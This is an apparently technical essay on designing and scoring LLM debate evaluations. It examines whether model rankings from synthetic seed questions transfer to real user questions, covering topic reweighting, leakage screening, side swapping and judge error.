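| Question generator | Multiple choice, answer key | Open-ended, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.753 | 0.456 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.418 |
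| Five generators combined | 0.907 | 0.610 |

With gpt-4.1-mini as the generator, the multiple-choice questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. That generator tended to write long questions, and across generators, longer questions correlated with higher scores relative to the human-written set. Majurski and Matuszek think the extra detail steers the answering model toward the correct answer.

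Agreement was lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones for 10 of the 13 generators. Debates are closer to the open-ended format, because an LLM judge reads free text. The best generator for multiple-choice questions was not the best for open-ended ones, so evidence that a generator works in one format may not hold in another.

The human-written questions were also partly the work of language models. Many made sense only alongside the passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so Llama-4-Maverick rewrote them to stand alone, and a language model supplied the wrong options for multiple choice. Llama-4-Maverick also generated the synthetic multiple-choice set that agreed best with the human set. Majurski and Matuszek report that two other rewriting models gave nearly the same results, so the rewriting is less likely to have produced the agreement.

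They also tried to reproduce six subjects of MMLU-Pro by generating questions from free textbooks. The resulting model rankings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the original test, although the topics did not match exactly. Of the 120 generated questions they checked by hand, 111 were well formed and had a correct answer.

### Valid questions that were easier

Synthetic questions can produce a different ranking from human-written ones even when the questions are correct. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests understanding of what negated statements imply, and DROP requires operations such as counting and subtraction over the facts in a passage. After many rounds of prompt writing, 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions met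 the original guidelines.

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-processing researchers which questions better followed the guidelines. The researchers preferred the generated question slightly more often than the human-written one on both tests. For the comparison of models, Gill and colleagues kept only valid generated questions on which at least two of three human annotators gave the same answer. Five models took the tests, without debate, and an answer key determined their scores:

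| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, synthetic | DROP, human | DROP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

(The CondaQA figures are percentages correct. The DROP figures measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the key.)

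Every model scored higher on the synthetic versions of DROP and CondaQA, but only the CondaQA ranking changed. On DROP, all the models gained a similar amount, between 17 and 24 points, so their order stayed the same (tau = 1). On CondaQA, the gains were smaller but varied more, from 0.4 to 14.3 points, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first (tau = −0.2).

A stricter measure on CondaQA counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage. Llama-3.3-70B ranked first on the human-written questions, with 51.2%, and last on the synthetic ones, with 36.4%.

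Chance could account for part of the change. The CondaQA scores on human-written questions are consistent with a total of 116 answers, so only 13 correct answers separate the first model from the last. Still, Gill and colleagues are right that valid questions are not enough. Checking that each question was clear and had a correct answer did not ensure that the models ranked in the same order.

### Four mechanisms, and what a debate might do to them

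At least four mechanisms could make a ranking depend on the source of the questions. Each has some evidence from evaluations without debate. Nobody has measured these mechanisms in debates, so the claims about debates below rest on argument.

**Ceiling effects.** If one model answers 90 of 100 human-written questions correctly and another answers 80, ten answers separate them. On easier questions they might get 99 and 98, and one more mistake by the better model would erase its lead. Besides the questions by gpt-4.1-mini, the RAG study includes a clear case of this. On a measure of how well the search ranked relevant text, all the settings scored high on synthetic questions, but the setting that retrieved least was clearly worse on most sets of human questions. Average tau on that measure was only 0.08.

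A debate should weaken this effect, because the candidates can ask each other harder questions, as in Auto-Arena's debate about an infinite series. But a debate on an easy seed question could still produce a clear winner, with the verdict depending more on skill in attack or clarity of style, and less on knowledge, than it would on a harder question. If the candidates don't find a harder question to ask, an easy seed question could also lead to more ties.

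In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write the texts for a translation test and score the translations. Each model gained an advantage from either role and a larger one from both, enough to rank itself first against the consensus of the other models. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the texts, which reflect each model's own style even when it is instructed to vary them. They found the same bias in an open-ended task based on Chatbot Arena, which, like the translation test, did not involve debate.

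A model's advantage on questions it wrote is not always so visible. *Silencer* (2025) finds that model-written tests tend to favour the model that wrote them, for several reasons besides its stylistic preferences, and that some models score lower than they should on model-written tests in general. In the CondaQA study, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the synthetic questions, gained only 3 points when they replaced the human ones, while GPT-4o, from the same company, gained 14.

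In a debate, the advantage should be smaller if both candidates ask the same number of follow-up questions, since neither then has more chances to ask questions that favour it. This would fit the small effect of swapping Auto-Arena's question generator, though that result could also be chance. But if a judge belongs to the generator's family, its bias toward a related candidate might add to the effect of the questions, as in the translation test. Auto-Arena's rule against such judges removes the most obvious form of this problem but not any advantage from the seed questions.

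Synthetic questions can cover a different mix of topics from human ones, because generators that work through a set of documents tend to cover it evenly, while people ask about what they need. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, class schedules made up 27% of the students' queries but 8% of the synthetic questions, while internships made up 2% of the students' queries and 10% of the synthetic questions. Even when each synthetic question is well written, this mismatch can change a ranking if the candidates are strong on different topics.

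A debate is unlikely to correct the mix, because follow-up questions usually stay close to the seed question. The format could magnify the effect, since a candidate weak on the opening topic has to answer several questions about it instead of one.

Synthetic questions tend to be worded more cleanly than human ones. They are usually complete and specific, whereas users leave things out. Topic alone does not explain the gap in Kucia and Gawlik's results, because scores on the students' queries were lower in six of the seven largest shared categories. Length is only a rough sign of clean wording. Synthetic questions were longer than human ones in the search studies, but in CondaQA the human-written questions were longer and also harder.

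Wording should affect the opening of a debate much as it affects a single answer. Given only "Session end date?", one candidate might ask which university the student attends and the other might guess. Each can attack the other's reply, and a judge might prefer a confident guess to a sensible request for more information. The effect should fade in later rounds, because the candidates will probably write complete follow-up questions however the seed question was worded.

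## Choosing the two question sets

Before comparing synthetic questions with real ones, an evaluator has to decide whose questions count as real by defining the *population*, which is all the questions the ranking is supposed to hold for. "Real-world questions" is too vague to sample from, so the definition should specify who asks, where and when, as in "questions that students at this faculty will ask its chatbot next term". The evaluator then draws the real questions from that population, and only afterwards decides how the synthetic set should relate to them.

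The choice of questions can change which model ranks first. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a tool that labels 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, so evaluators can assemble a test for a particular use. Fifteen open models answered the questions without debate. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first and Qwen3-30B second on a general mix of English questions, but the two swapped places on questions chosen to suit a legal chatbot.

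### Sources of user questions

No public source is a random sample of what people ask language models. WildChat is probably the closest to everyday use. It is a log of conversations with chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI let people use for free in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it likely the best public dataset, but notes that its users are anonymous and do not represent ChatGPT users in general.

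*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with random samples of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the study periods, in 2024, simple factual lookups made up 49.2% of tasks on Copilot and 16.6% on WildChat, while text generation made up 11.6% on Copilot and 55.3% on WildChat. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine, which probably raises its share of lookups. Still, a WildChat sample would overrate a model that writes well but is poor at looking things up.

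WildChat also contains many automated prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson traced large spikes in the later data to identical templates for tasks such as translation, and used only conversations from before September 2024. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. It also drops very short prompts. Dropping them suits its purpose of testing explanations of model behaviour, but would remove a query like "Timetable?" from a sample meant to represent users.

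LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of a million conversations, comes from a public demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Many of its users came to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes its conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Other sets of arena prompts probably share this bias, though their languages differ. Lushtaku and colleagues found that at least half of the data in each of three Chatbot Arena releases was in English, while another arena, ComparIA, had much more French.

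WildChat records the time and a scrambled IP address for each conversation, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither timestamps nor user identifiers (*RAW*, 2026). An evaluator needs timestamps to select recent questions, and identifiers to prevent a few heavy users from dominating the sample. In one group of conversations analysed in *RAW*, 76% came from repeat users, and allowing for this made the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, 6.55 times as large. Taking one question per user avoids the problem but gives an occasional user as much weight as a daily one, so the evaluator should say whether the sample is meant to represent users or questions.

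For a team with a running product, its own traffic is usually the best match. But a log shows what people ask the present model, and they may ask a new one different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) splits the effect of replacing a model into two parts: the difference between the models on prompts people wrote for the old one, and the change in the new model's performance once people adapt their prompts to it. If the new model scores 3 points lower on the logged prompts but gains 5 points when users adapt, it will do 2 points better in use than the old model. The larger the gap on the logged prompts, the more users would have to change their prompts to reverse the order. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, which suggests that adaptation may be small, though they did not study people switching models.

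A team without traffic can ask its intended users for queries. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 before launch. That many is enough to reveal a neglected topic or a large difference in length, but not to detect a small difference in win rates.

Some questions from any source will be unusable, for instance because they refer to an attachment. Excluding them can distort the mix of topics, so the evaluator should count exclusions by topic. Kucia and Gawlik could match every student query about the academic calendar to a document, but only 47% of those about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives. A debate doesn't require an answer key, so it could use many of the queries they had to leave out.

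### Independent samples, matched samples and twins

The simplest design uses two *independent samples*. The evaluator draws real questions from the population and generates synthetic ones in the usual way, without adjusting either set to resemble the other. This tests whether the generator's ordinary output gives the same result as users' questions. If the results differ, the design alone won't show whether topic, difficulty or wording is responsible.

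With *matched samples*, the evaluator selects questions so that both sets have the same number at each difficulty level within each topic. Any remaining difference in win rates must come from chance or from another difference between synthetic and real questions, such as wording. But matching also removes differences in topic mix, which matter in practice. If a generator writes far too many mathematics questions, the evaluator discards the surplus and may find that win rates agree, even though the generator's unfiltered output would have given a misleading ranking.

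Starting from the same material is not enough to match difficulty. Gill and colleagues used the same passages and guidelines as the human writers and still got easier questions. They suspect that the detailed prompts and filters that made their questions valid may also have made them easier. They also warn that tuning prompts for difficulty would amount to searching for questions that models fail, which can produce unnatural questions. Generating a large pool and selecting from it is safer, although the selected questions may not be typical of what the generator produces.

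In a *twin* design, each real question has a synthetic counterpart, and the evaluator compares the debates pair by pair. Topic varies much less within a pair than between two unpaired samples. If the generator rephrases the real question, the comparison should isolate the effect of wording. But a generator that works only from a description, such as "a student wants to know when the exam session ends", also supplies the details, so the twins can differ in both wording and details.

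Paired questions can still differ in quality. In *SCAN* (2025), five experts each compared 20 generated questions with the user questions they were paired with. They judged the generated question better in 49% of cases and the original better in 9%. A clear generated question may be easier to answer than the vague original it is paired with, so pairing alone does not make the two sets equally difficult.

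Studies of other question properties face the same trade-off. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tests whether search results depend on a query's dialect or political slant. Natural queries that differ in dialect also differ in topic, while constructed pairs control the topic but may not resemble what people write. The study uses both and relies on their agreement. An evaluator who can afford both independent samples and twins should likewise use both. One who can afford only one should choose independent samples, provided that every question has a topic label, because the labels allow the evaluator to estimate the effect of the topic mix afterwards.

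### Correcting for the topic mix

Suppose models A and B debate mathematics and writing questions, with no ties. A wins 70% of the mathematics debates and 45% of the writing debates, on synthetic and user questions alike. The two sets differ only in their shares of each topic:

| Question set | Mathematics | Writing | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| User | 15% | 85% | 48.75% |

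A is ahead on the synthetic questions and behind on the user questions, although its win rate within each topic is the same in both sets. It loses its lead when mathematics makes up less than 20% of the questions.

Real models vary this much between subjects. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of model pairs ranked in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points when averaged across subjects.

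*Reweighting* repairs the ranking in the example. The evaluator keeps the win rate for each topic from the synthetic debates but weights it by that topic's share of user questions:

reweighted win rate = sum over topics of (user share × synthetic win rate)

For A, reweighting gives 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 45% = 48.75%, exactly its win rate on user questions. Any gap that remained after reweighting would have to come from chance or from differences within topics.

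Each category's share of user questions can be estimated from many more questions than the debates use, because labelling a question takes much less work than debating it. Both question sets need the same category labels. Kucia and Gawlik derived their categories from the students' queries and fixed them before labelling the synthetic questions, so the categories reflect what students want to know rather than how the documents are organized.

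Reweighting makes the result somewhat less precise. If the 50–50 synthetic set contains 40 debates, the 20 on writing carry 85% of the weight. The result is about as precise as one from 27 debates split 85–15.

It also fails when the synthetic set lacks a topic. Suppose 15% of user questions concern mathematics, 60% writing and 25% health, but the synthetic set has no health questions. Mathematics and writing contribute 37.5 points to A's win rate, so the total could lie anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, depending on A's unmeasured win rate on health. Dropping health and rescaling the other shares gives 50%, but this assumes that A does as well on health as on the other topics combined.

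Generating more synthetic questions may not cover a missing topic. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, the academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' queries but none of the 1,851 synthetic questions. A random 165 of the synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and the rest mostly covered more documents. The evaluator has to tell the generator to write about the missing topic.

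Synthetic and real questions can differ even when they share a broad topic label. If the synthetic mathematics questions are all calculus and the users ask about percentages, giving mathematics questions more or less weight won't correct the mismatch.

### Crossing generators with candidates

If a single generator writes all the synthetic questions, the evaluator can't separate the effect of machine authorship from that model's habits. To separate them, the evaluator can *cross* several generators with the candidates, so that every pair of candidates debates questions from every generator. All the generators should receive the same prompt and write the same number of questions on each topic.

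At least one generator should be unrelated to any candidate. If A beats B in 62% of debates on A's questions, 56% on an unrelated generator's and 55% on B's, A seems to gain 6 points from its own questions and B 1 point from its own. Without the unrelated generator, the evaluator would see a 7-point difference but couldn't tell how much of it came from each model's advantage. Auto-Arena's experiment with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as generators has no unrelated generator, so its 3.1-point difference could reflect an advantage for either model or for both. Several unrelated generators are better than one, since the questions from any one of them may happen to suit a candidate.

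*Silencer* had each of seven models write test questions and answer the questions written by all seven, without debate. It separates three possible sources of a model's advantage on its own questions. On mathematics, the model's wording and its choice of questions each had a small effect. Errors in the answer key that the model repeated when taking the test had an effect about four times as large. A debate without an answer key should avoid most of that effect, but it could return if the judges use a reference answer written by a candidate or a closely related model.

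Mixing questions from several generators also reduces any one model's advantage. In *Silencer*, after other corrections, moving from three generators to seven cut the average advantage from 3.1% to 0.8% of the reference models' average score, without enlarging the test. But in Majurski and Matuszek's comparison, the best single generator reproduced the human ranking better than five generators combined. The evaluator should therefore report results for each generator before pooling them.

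### Measuring difficulty with outside models

To match the two sets on difficulty, the evaluator needs to measure difficulty without using the candidates. Keeping only the questions that A gets wrong, for example, would by itself make A look weak. The evaluator can have a panel of unrelated models answer each question and use the share that answer correctly to estimate how hard it is. The panel should include both weak and strong models, because weak models alone would fail many of the questions that separate strong candidates, and strong models alone would solve most of those that separate weak ones.

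The two sets should match in both the average and the spread of their difficulty. A set where half the panel solves each question has the same average difficulty as an even mix of trivial and impossible questions, but the mix may produce many more ties. The evaluator should also read the questions that no panel member solves, since some will be faulty.

Writing and advice questions have no right answer, so we can't measure their difficulty by counting correct replies. One option is to have judges compare replies from a strong and a weak panel member. If the strong model wins about equally often on both question sets, the sets separate models to a similar degree. This is only a rough substitute for measuring difficulty, and the result depends on the judges.

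### Screening for leakage

Human-written questions may have been online for years, and a candidate that saw them in training has an advantage it lacks on fresh synthetic questions. Suppose A and B are equally good, but only A trained on the human-written set. A might then win 50% of debates on synthetic questions and 58% on human-written ones. The synthetic result is correct, but it appears not to carry over to real questions.

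Leakage also seems to explain why some models in *Silencer* did badly on machine-written tests in general. The human-written benchmark used for comparison had apparently leaked into their training data, which inflated their scores on that benchmark.

*SCAN* checks for leakage by matching 50-character strings, as Auto-Arena does, and by comparing meaning. It matches shorter questions whole, which works poorly for users' queries because one like "Session end date?" will match many web pages by coincidence. Dates are more reliable, because a question first asked after all the candidates finished training cannot have leaked unless it repeats an older one. The largest WildChat release ends in July 2025, so newer models may have trained on any of it. A team's own recent traffic is safer, if no model provider trains on it.

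A model can also benefit from training on similar questions, an advantage that a search for exact copies would miss. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Chatbot Arena data to 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the mixture. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena prompts, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but their experiment gives a good reason not to rely on arena prompts alone.

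The evaluator should screen both sets by the same rule and report results with and without the flagged questions. Removing them may change the topic mix, because standard textbook problems are the most likely to appear online.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

A published check should identify the population its real questions represent and list the topics in both sets. If a set has exactly ten questions per category, somebody designed the mix, since users' questions almost never divide so evenly. If the report gives only overall win rates, readers can't reweight them to match a different mix of topics.

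Another warning sign is that the question generator is unnamed, or that the only generator is also a competitor. It also helps to check the generator's prompt, because an example taken from the human-written set can make the two sets artificially alike. This may have happened with Auto-Arena's triangle problem.

Readers can easily spot large differences in length or difficulty between the sets if the report prints sample questions or scores. If most models score near 100% on one set, their scores on it can hardly be used to rank them. Filtering is harder to spot. If people discarded two thirds of the synthetic questions, for example, the result applies only to questions filtered in the same way.

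Readers can compare the date of the human-written questions with the release dates of the candidate models. If the questions are older than the models and the report describes no leakage test, a difference in win rates may reflect what the models had already seen. For questions from a chat log, the report should also give the number of users and the rule for removing duplicates. Without these details, readers can't rule out that 500 "user questions" include hundreds of copies of one automated template.

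## Running and scoring the debates so that only the questions differ

The evaluator runs the same debates on both question sets. A difference in win rates is an effect of the questions only if nothing else changed between the two runs. The evaluator can easily prevent some changes, such as a switch to a different judge. But the questions themselves may cause a judge to make more mistakes or declare more ties on one set than on the other. The evaluator can measure these effects but can't prevent them.

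### What to hold fixed

Both runs need the same candidate versions, prompts, sampling settings and word limits, and the same judges with the same instructions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that companies update the models they host, sometimes without notice. If the evaluator runs the synthetic debates in March and the real ones in May, the judge may have changed. Running debates from both sets in random order over the same few days avoids this.

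For a transfer check, the evaluator should fix the judges, pairings and number of rounds in advance, because formats that adapt as they go could treat the two question sets differently. Auto-Arena chooses judges based on the current ranking, so separate tournaments on the two question sets could end up with different judges. Cao and Zhao let the judge ask for more rounds, up to five in total, and give the win to the defender of the official answer if there is still no clear winner. Harder questions might therefore lead to longer debates and more of these default wins.

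Exam questions come with official reference answers, synthetic questions usually have ones that a model wrote, and users' questions have none. A judge given official answers for the exam questions and nothing for the others will probably make fewer mistakes on the exam questions. To avoid this, the evaluator can have one unrelated model write reference answers for both sets, or give the judges none. The official answers can still be used afterwards to check the judges.

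The same word limit can also affect the two question sets differently. With 300 words per turn, a candidate can easily answer a question like "Timetable?" but may not be able to finish a proof. Counting the truncated turns in each set shows whether this happened.

### Swapping sides

One candidate has to speak first, and in some formats one has to defend the less plausible position. *Side swapping* means running every debate twice, with the candidates switching roles the second time.

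Assigning the roles at random is not enough in a small study. Suppose A and B are equally good, and whoever speaks first wins 60% of the time. If A speaks first in 20 of 30 synthetic debates and in 10 of 30 user debates, its expected win rates are 53.3% and 46.7%, a gap of 6.7 points due only to speaking order. Random assignment produces a split at least as uneven as 20–10 in about one in ten sets of 30 debates.

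Roles can matter much more than this. Moniri and colleagues had each of their nine models debate a copy of itself twice on each of the 25 topics, with the roles swapped. If the verdicts were coin tosses, one copy would win both debates on about half of the topics. For every model, this happened on at most five. On the other 20 or more, each copy won once, so the same role won both times (assuming the judge always named a winner, as instructed). The side a debater had to argue, or its place in the speaking order, usually decided the verdict.

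Swapping sides cancels the advantage of having the easier role, but it doesn't make a lopsided question informative. If the role decides the verdict, each candidate wins once, so both have a 50% win rate on that question regardless of skill. For example, A might win 80% of debates on evenly balanced questions. If 20% of the synthetic questions are lopsided, A's win rate on the synthetic set is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. If half of the human-written questions are lopsided, A's win rate on that set is 65%, even though A's skill is the same.

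The evaluator should therefore report how many questions in each set ended in a 1–1 tie. If roles have no effect and a candidate wins a share *p* of its debates, at most about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the questions should end in a tie, or 32% when *p* = 80%. A much larger share suggests that the roles are deciding the debates.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score the two debates on each question. Moniri and colleagues count a topic as won only if a model wins both debates, whereas Cao and Zhao count every debate separately. The choice makes a large difference if the evaluator then drops the draws, where each model wins one debate. If roles have no effect, a candidate that wins 60% of its debates will win both debates on 36% of questions, lose both on 16% and draw the remaining 48%. Counting every debate, or counting each draw as half a win, gives a win rate of 60%. Dropping the draws raises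 it to 36 / 52 = 69%, which exaggerates the candidate's lead by doubling it from 70 to 141 Elo points. The second debate also adds some precision, though usually less than a debate on a new question would.

Cao and Zhao's debate format is unequal by design, with one model defending the official answer and the other attacking it. Against DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of its debates as defender and 12% as attacker. The format needs an official answer for every question, so it doesn't suit most user questions. If a synthetic question's answer key is wrong, one model would have to defend a mistake.

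### Scoring the opening answers separately

The candidates write the follow-up questions in both sets of debates. Similar win rates can therefore mean either that the candidates handle both sets of seed questions equally well, or that much of the exchange was no longer about the seed question.

Separate verdicts on the opening answers show which. Candidate A's results might look like this:

| What the judges read | Synthetic | User | Difference |
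|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| Full debate | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

In this invented example, A's lead in first answers is much smaller on users' questions than on synthetic ones. This drop is barely visible after the later rounds, where the debate win rate transfers to within 3 points. A company whose users ask one question and leave should still go by the opening answers. If the difference were about 14 points in both rows, the follow-up questions would not be making the drop harder to see.

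It is better to ask both candidates for an answer before the debate starts, and to show the judges these answers in both orders, than to copy the opening answers from the transcript. In Auto-Arena, the second candidate answers the seed question after reading and criticizing the opponent's answer, which may help it. The extra answers and judgments take a few more calls per question but no more debates.

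### How judge error imitates a shift

Suppose A deserves to win a share *p* of its debates, and the judge names the wrong winner with probability *e*, whichever candidate deserved to win. A then keeps *p*(1 − *e*) of its deserved wins and gains (1 − *p*)*e* from B by mistake. Adding the two gives

observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e)p

| True win rate | e = 5% | e = 15% | e = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
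| 55% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| 65% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| 85% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% |

If A's true win rate is 85% on both question sets, but the judge errs 5% of the time on one set and 15% on the other, A appears to win 81.5% and 74.5% of the debates. The judge's errors alone create this 7-point difference. The difference is smaller when the candidates are closely matched, falling to one point if A's true win rate is 55%.

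Errors of this kind pull every win rate towards 50% but can't reverse the order of the models as long as the judge is right more than half the time. They can still change whether a model meets a threshold. If a team requires a measured win rate of at least 60%, a model with a true rate of 65% passes when *e* is 15% and fails when *e* is 25%.

Judge error can also hide a real change. A true win rate of 85% with a judge error rate of 15% and a true win rate of 77.2% with a judge error rate of 5% both produce an observed win rate of 74.5%.

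If the evaluator knew *e* for each set, the formula could be turned round to recover the true rate:

p = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

*e* is hard to estimate precisely. If people check 100 debates and find 15 wrong verdicts, the error rate is plausibly between 9% and 23%. An observed win rate of 74.5% would then mean a true rate between 80% and 95%. The correction is too rough to publish as a result, but it shows whether judge error could explain a difference.

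Three student volunteers in Moniri and colleagues' study each judged 50 debates between two Llama 2 models and agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81.3% overall. If the students were always right, GPT-4's error rate would be 18.7%, and a true win rate of 85% would appear as 72%. But the students presumably made some of the mistakes, since people also disagree with each other. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite human annotators agreeing only 63% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on another set of comparisons. It is safer to have several people judge each debate and to use the same people for both question sets, without telling them which set a debate came from.

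Checking debates by hand is slow. In Feng and colleagues' study, researchers needed an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of differing strength, and 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model. At ten minutes per debate, three people each checking 100 debates from each set would need 100 hours in total, and probably longer because a debate is longer than a pair of answers.

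### Judges do better on some questions than on others

Different error rates on the two sets are a concern because a judge that is good on one kind of question can be worse on another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including frontier models as of April 2026, on three sets of paired single answers, without debate. MT-Bench's labels record which answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness on harder tasks, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

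The first two number columns below show how often four of the judges agreed with the labels, leaving out comparisons that people had labelled as ties. The last two apply the formula above, treating every disagreement as a judge error:

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | True 85% appears as, MT-Bench | True 85% appears as, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 73% | 62% |
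| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 74% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 74% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 74% | 82% |

Two evaluators using different judges could report opposite shifts for the same candidate, even though the four judges look almost interchangeable on MT-Bench. If a transfer check compared questions like MT-Bench's with questions like JudgeBench's, GPT-4o would make a strong candidate seem 11 points worse on the latter, while Claude Opus 4.6 would make it seem 8 points better.

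These figures probably overstate the problem, since a synthetic and a human set on the same topics should differ less than MT-Bench and JudgeBench do. Some disagreement on MT-Bench also reflects differences in human taste. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several judges, including GPT-5.4, which might have done better with it. Still, the figures are good reason not to assume that a judge's accuracy on one set applies to another.

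The ranking of judges also changed between benchmarks. Ranked by chance-corrected agreement, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The rankings differ partly because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that tiny differences determine their rank.

Norman and colleagues also gave 16 of the judges each pair of answers in both orders. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder set. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. An evaluator can run this test on the opening answers in both question sets without human labels. It doesn't work on a full debate, because later turns respond to earlier ones and their order can't be reversed.

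Repeating the same call does not correct for a judge's position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, with one position winning about 69% of the time.

The difference in quality between the answers matters, as well as the difficulty of the question. Feng and colleagues gave judges 650 questions, some of them real user queries from WildChat, with six answers to each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of differing strength, and in the hard version one model wrote all six. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

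This could make the ceiling effect worse. If synthetic questions are so easy that both candidates answer them well, the answers are closer in quality, so the judge makes more errors and the win rate moves further towards 50%. The error rate would also vary between pairs of candidates, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

A panel reduces errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. If three judges each err independently in 15% of debates, their majority verdict is wrong in about 6%. If they all err on the same debates, the majority is still wrong in 15%. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%, a modest gain that suggests judges share many weaknesses.

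Another approach is to give better judges more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with a number for how sharply each judge's verdicts separate strong models from weak ones. They warn that if an evaluator treats unequal judges as equal, more data can make the ranking "more confidently wrong". In a transfer check, each judge would need a separate number for each question set. But the evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the judges are less accurate on one set or the candidates are more evenly matched there, because both bring win rates closer to 50%. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs some human verdicts, or questions with known answers, from each set.

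### Judges that favour a candidate

Each model argues both sides, so neither candidate gets the better role more often. But a judge that likes a particular style will favour the candidate who writes that way in either role. Moniri and colleagues argue that having each model argue both sides makes the evaluation fair however strong or weak the judge is, though they concede part of this problem, noting that a weak judge rewards the model that seems more factual over the one that is.

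Favouritism can put the weaker candidate ahead, which ordinary judge error can't do. Suppose A deserves to win 45% of its debates against B. If the judge wrongly gives A 20% of the debates B deserves to win, but gives B only 5% of the debates A deserves to win, A's observed win rate is 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 20% = 53.75%.

The best evidence on judges in debates comes from Cao and Zhao, who ran the same tournament of four models with seven different judges. Each debater took part in 300 debates per tournament. These are their win rates with six of the judges (the seventh was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the test questions, with results close to the original's):

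| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 64% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 42% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67% | 63% | 42% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Six of the seven judges ranked the debaters in the same order. The exception, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the win to the defender of the official answer. Because each model defended equally often, every model's win rate under Mistral 7B was about 50%.

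Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is robust to the choice of judge, which is reasonable for four models this far apart. The win rates, however, do depend on the judge. Mistral Large won 78% of its debates with GPT-4o mini as judge and 56% with Llama 3.1 8B, the shift towards 50% that the error formula predicts. If a judge distinguished between debaters as well as GPT-4o mini on one question set but only as well as Llama 3.1 8B on the other, Mistral Large's win rate would differ by 22 points between the sets, even with the ranking unchanged.

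The table shows little sign of favouritism. Mistral Large won less often when it judged its own debates than when either OpenAI model judged them. Compared with its results under the OpenAI judges, GPT-4o mini did about 5 points worse under Mistral Large but almost as well under Mixtral, another Mistral model.

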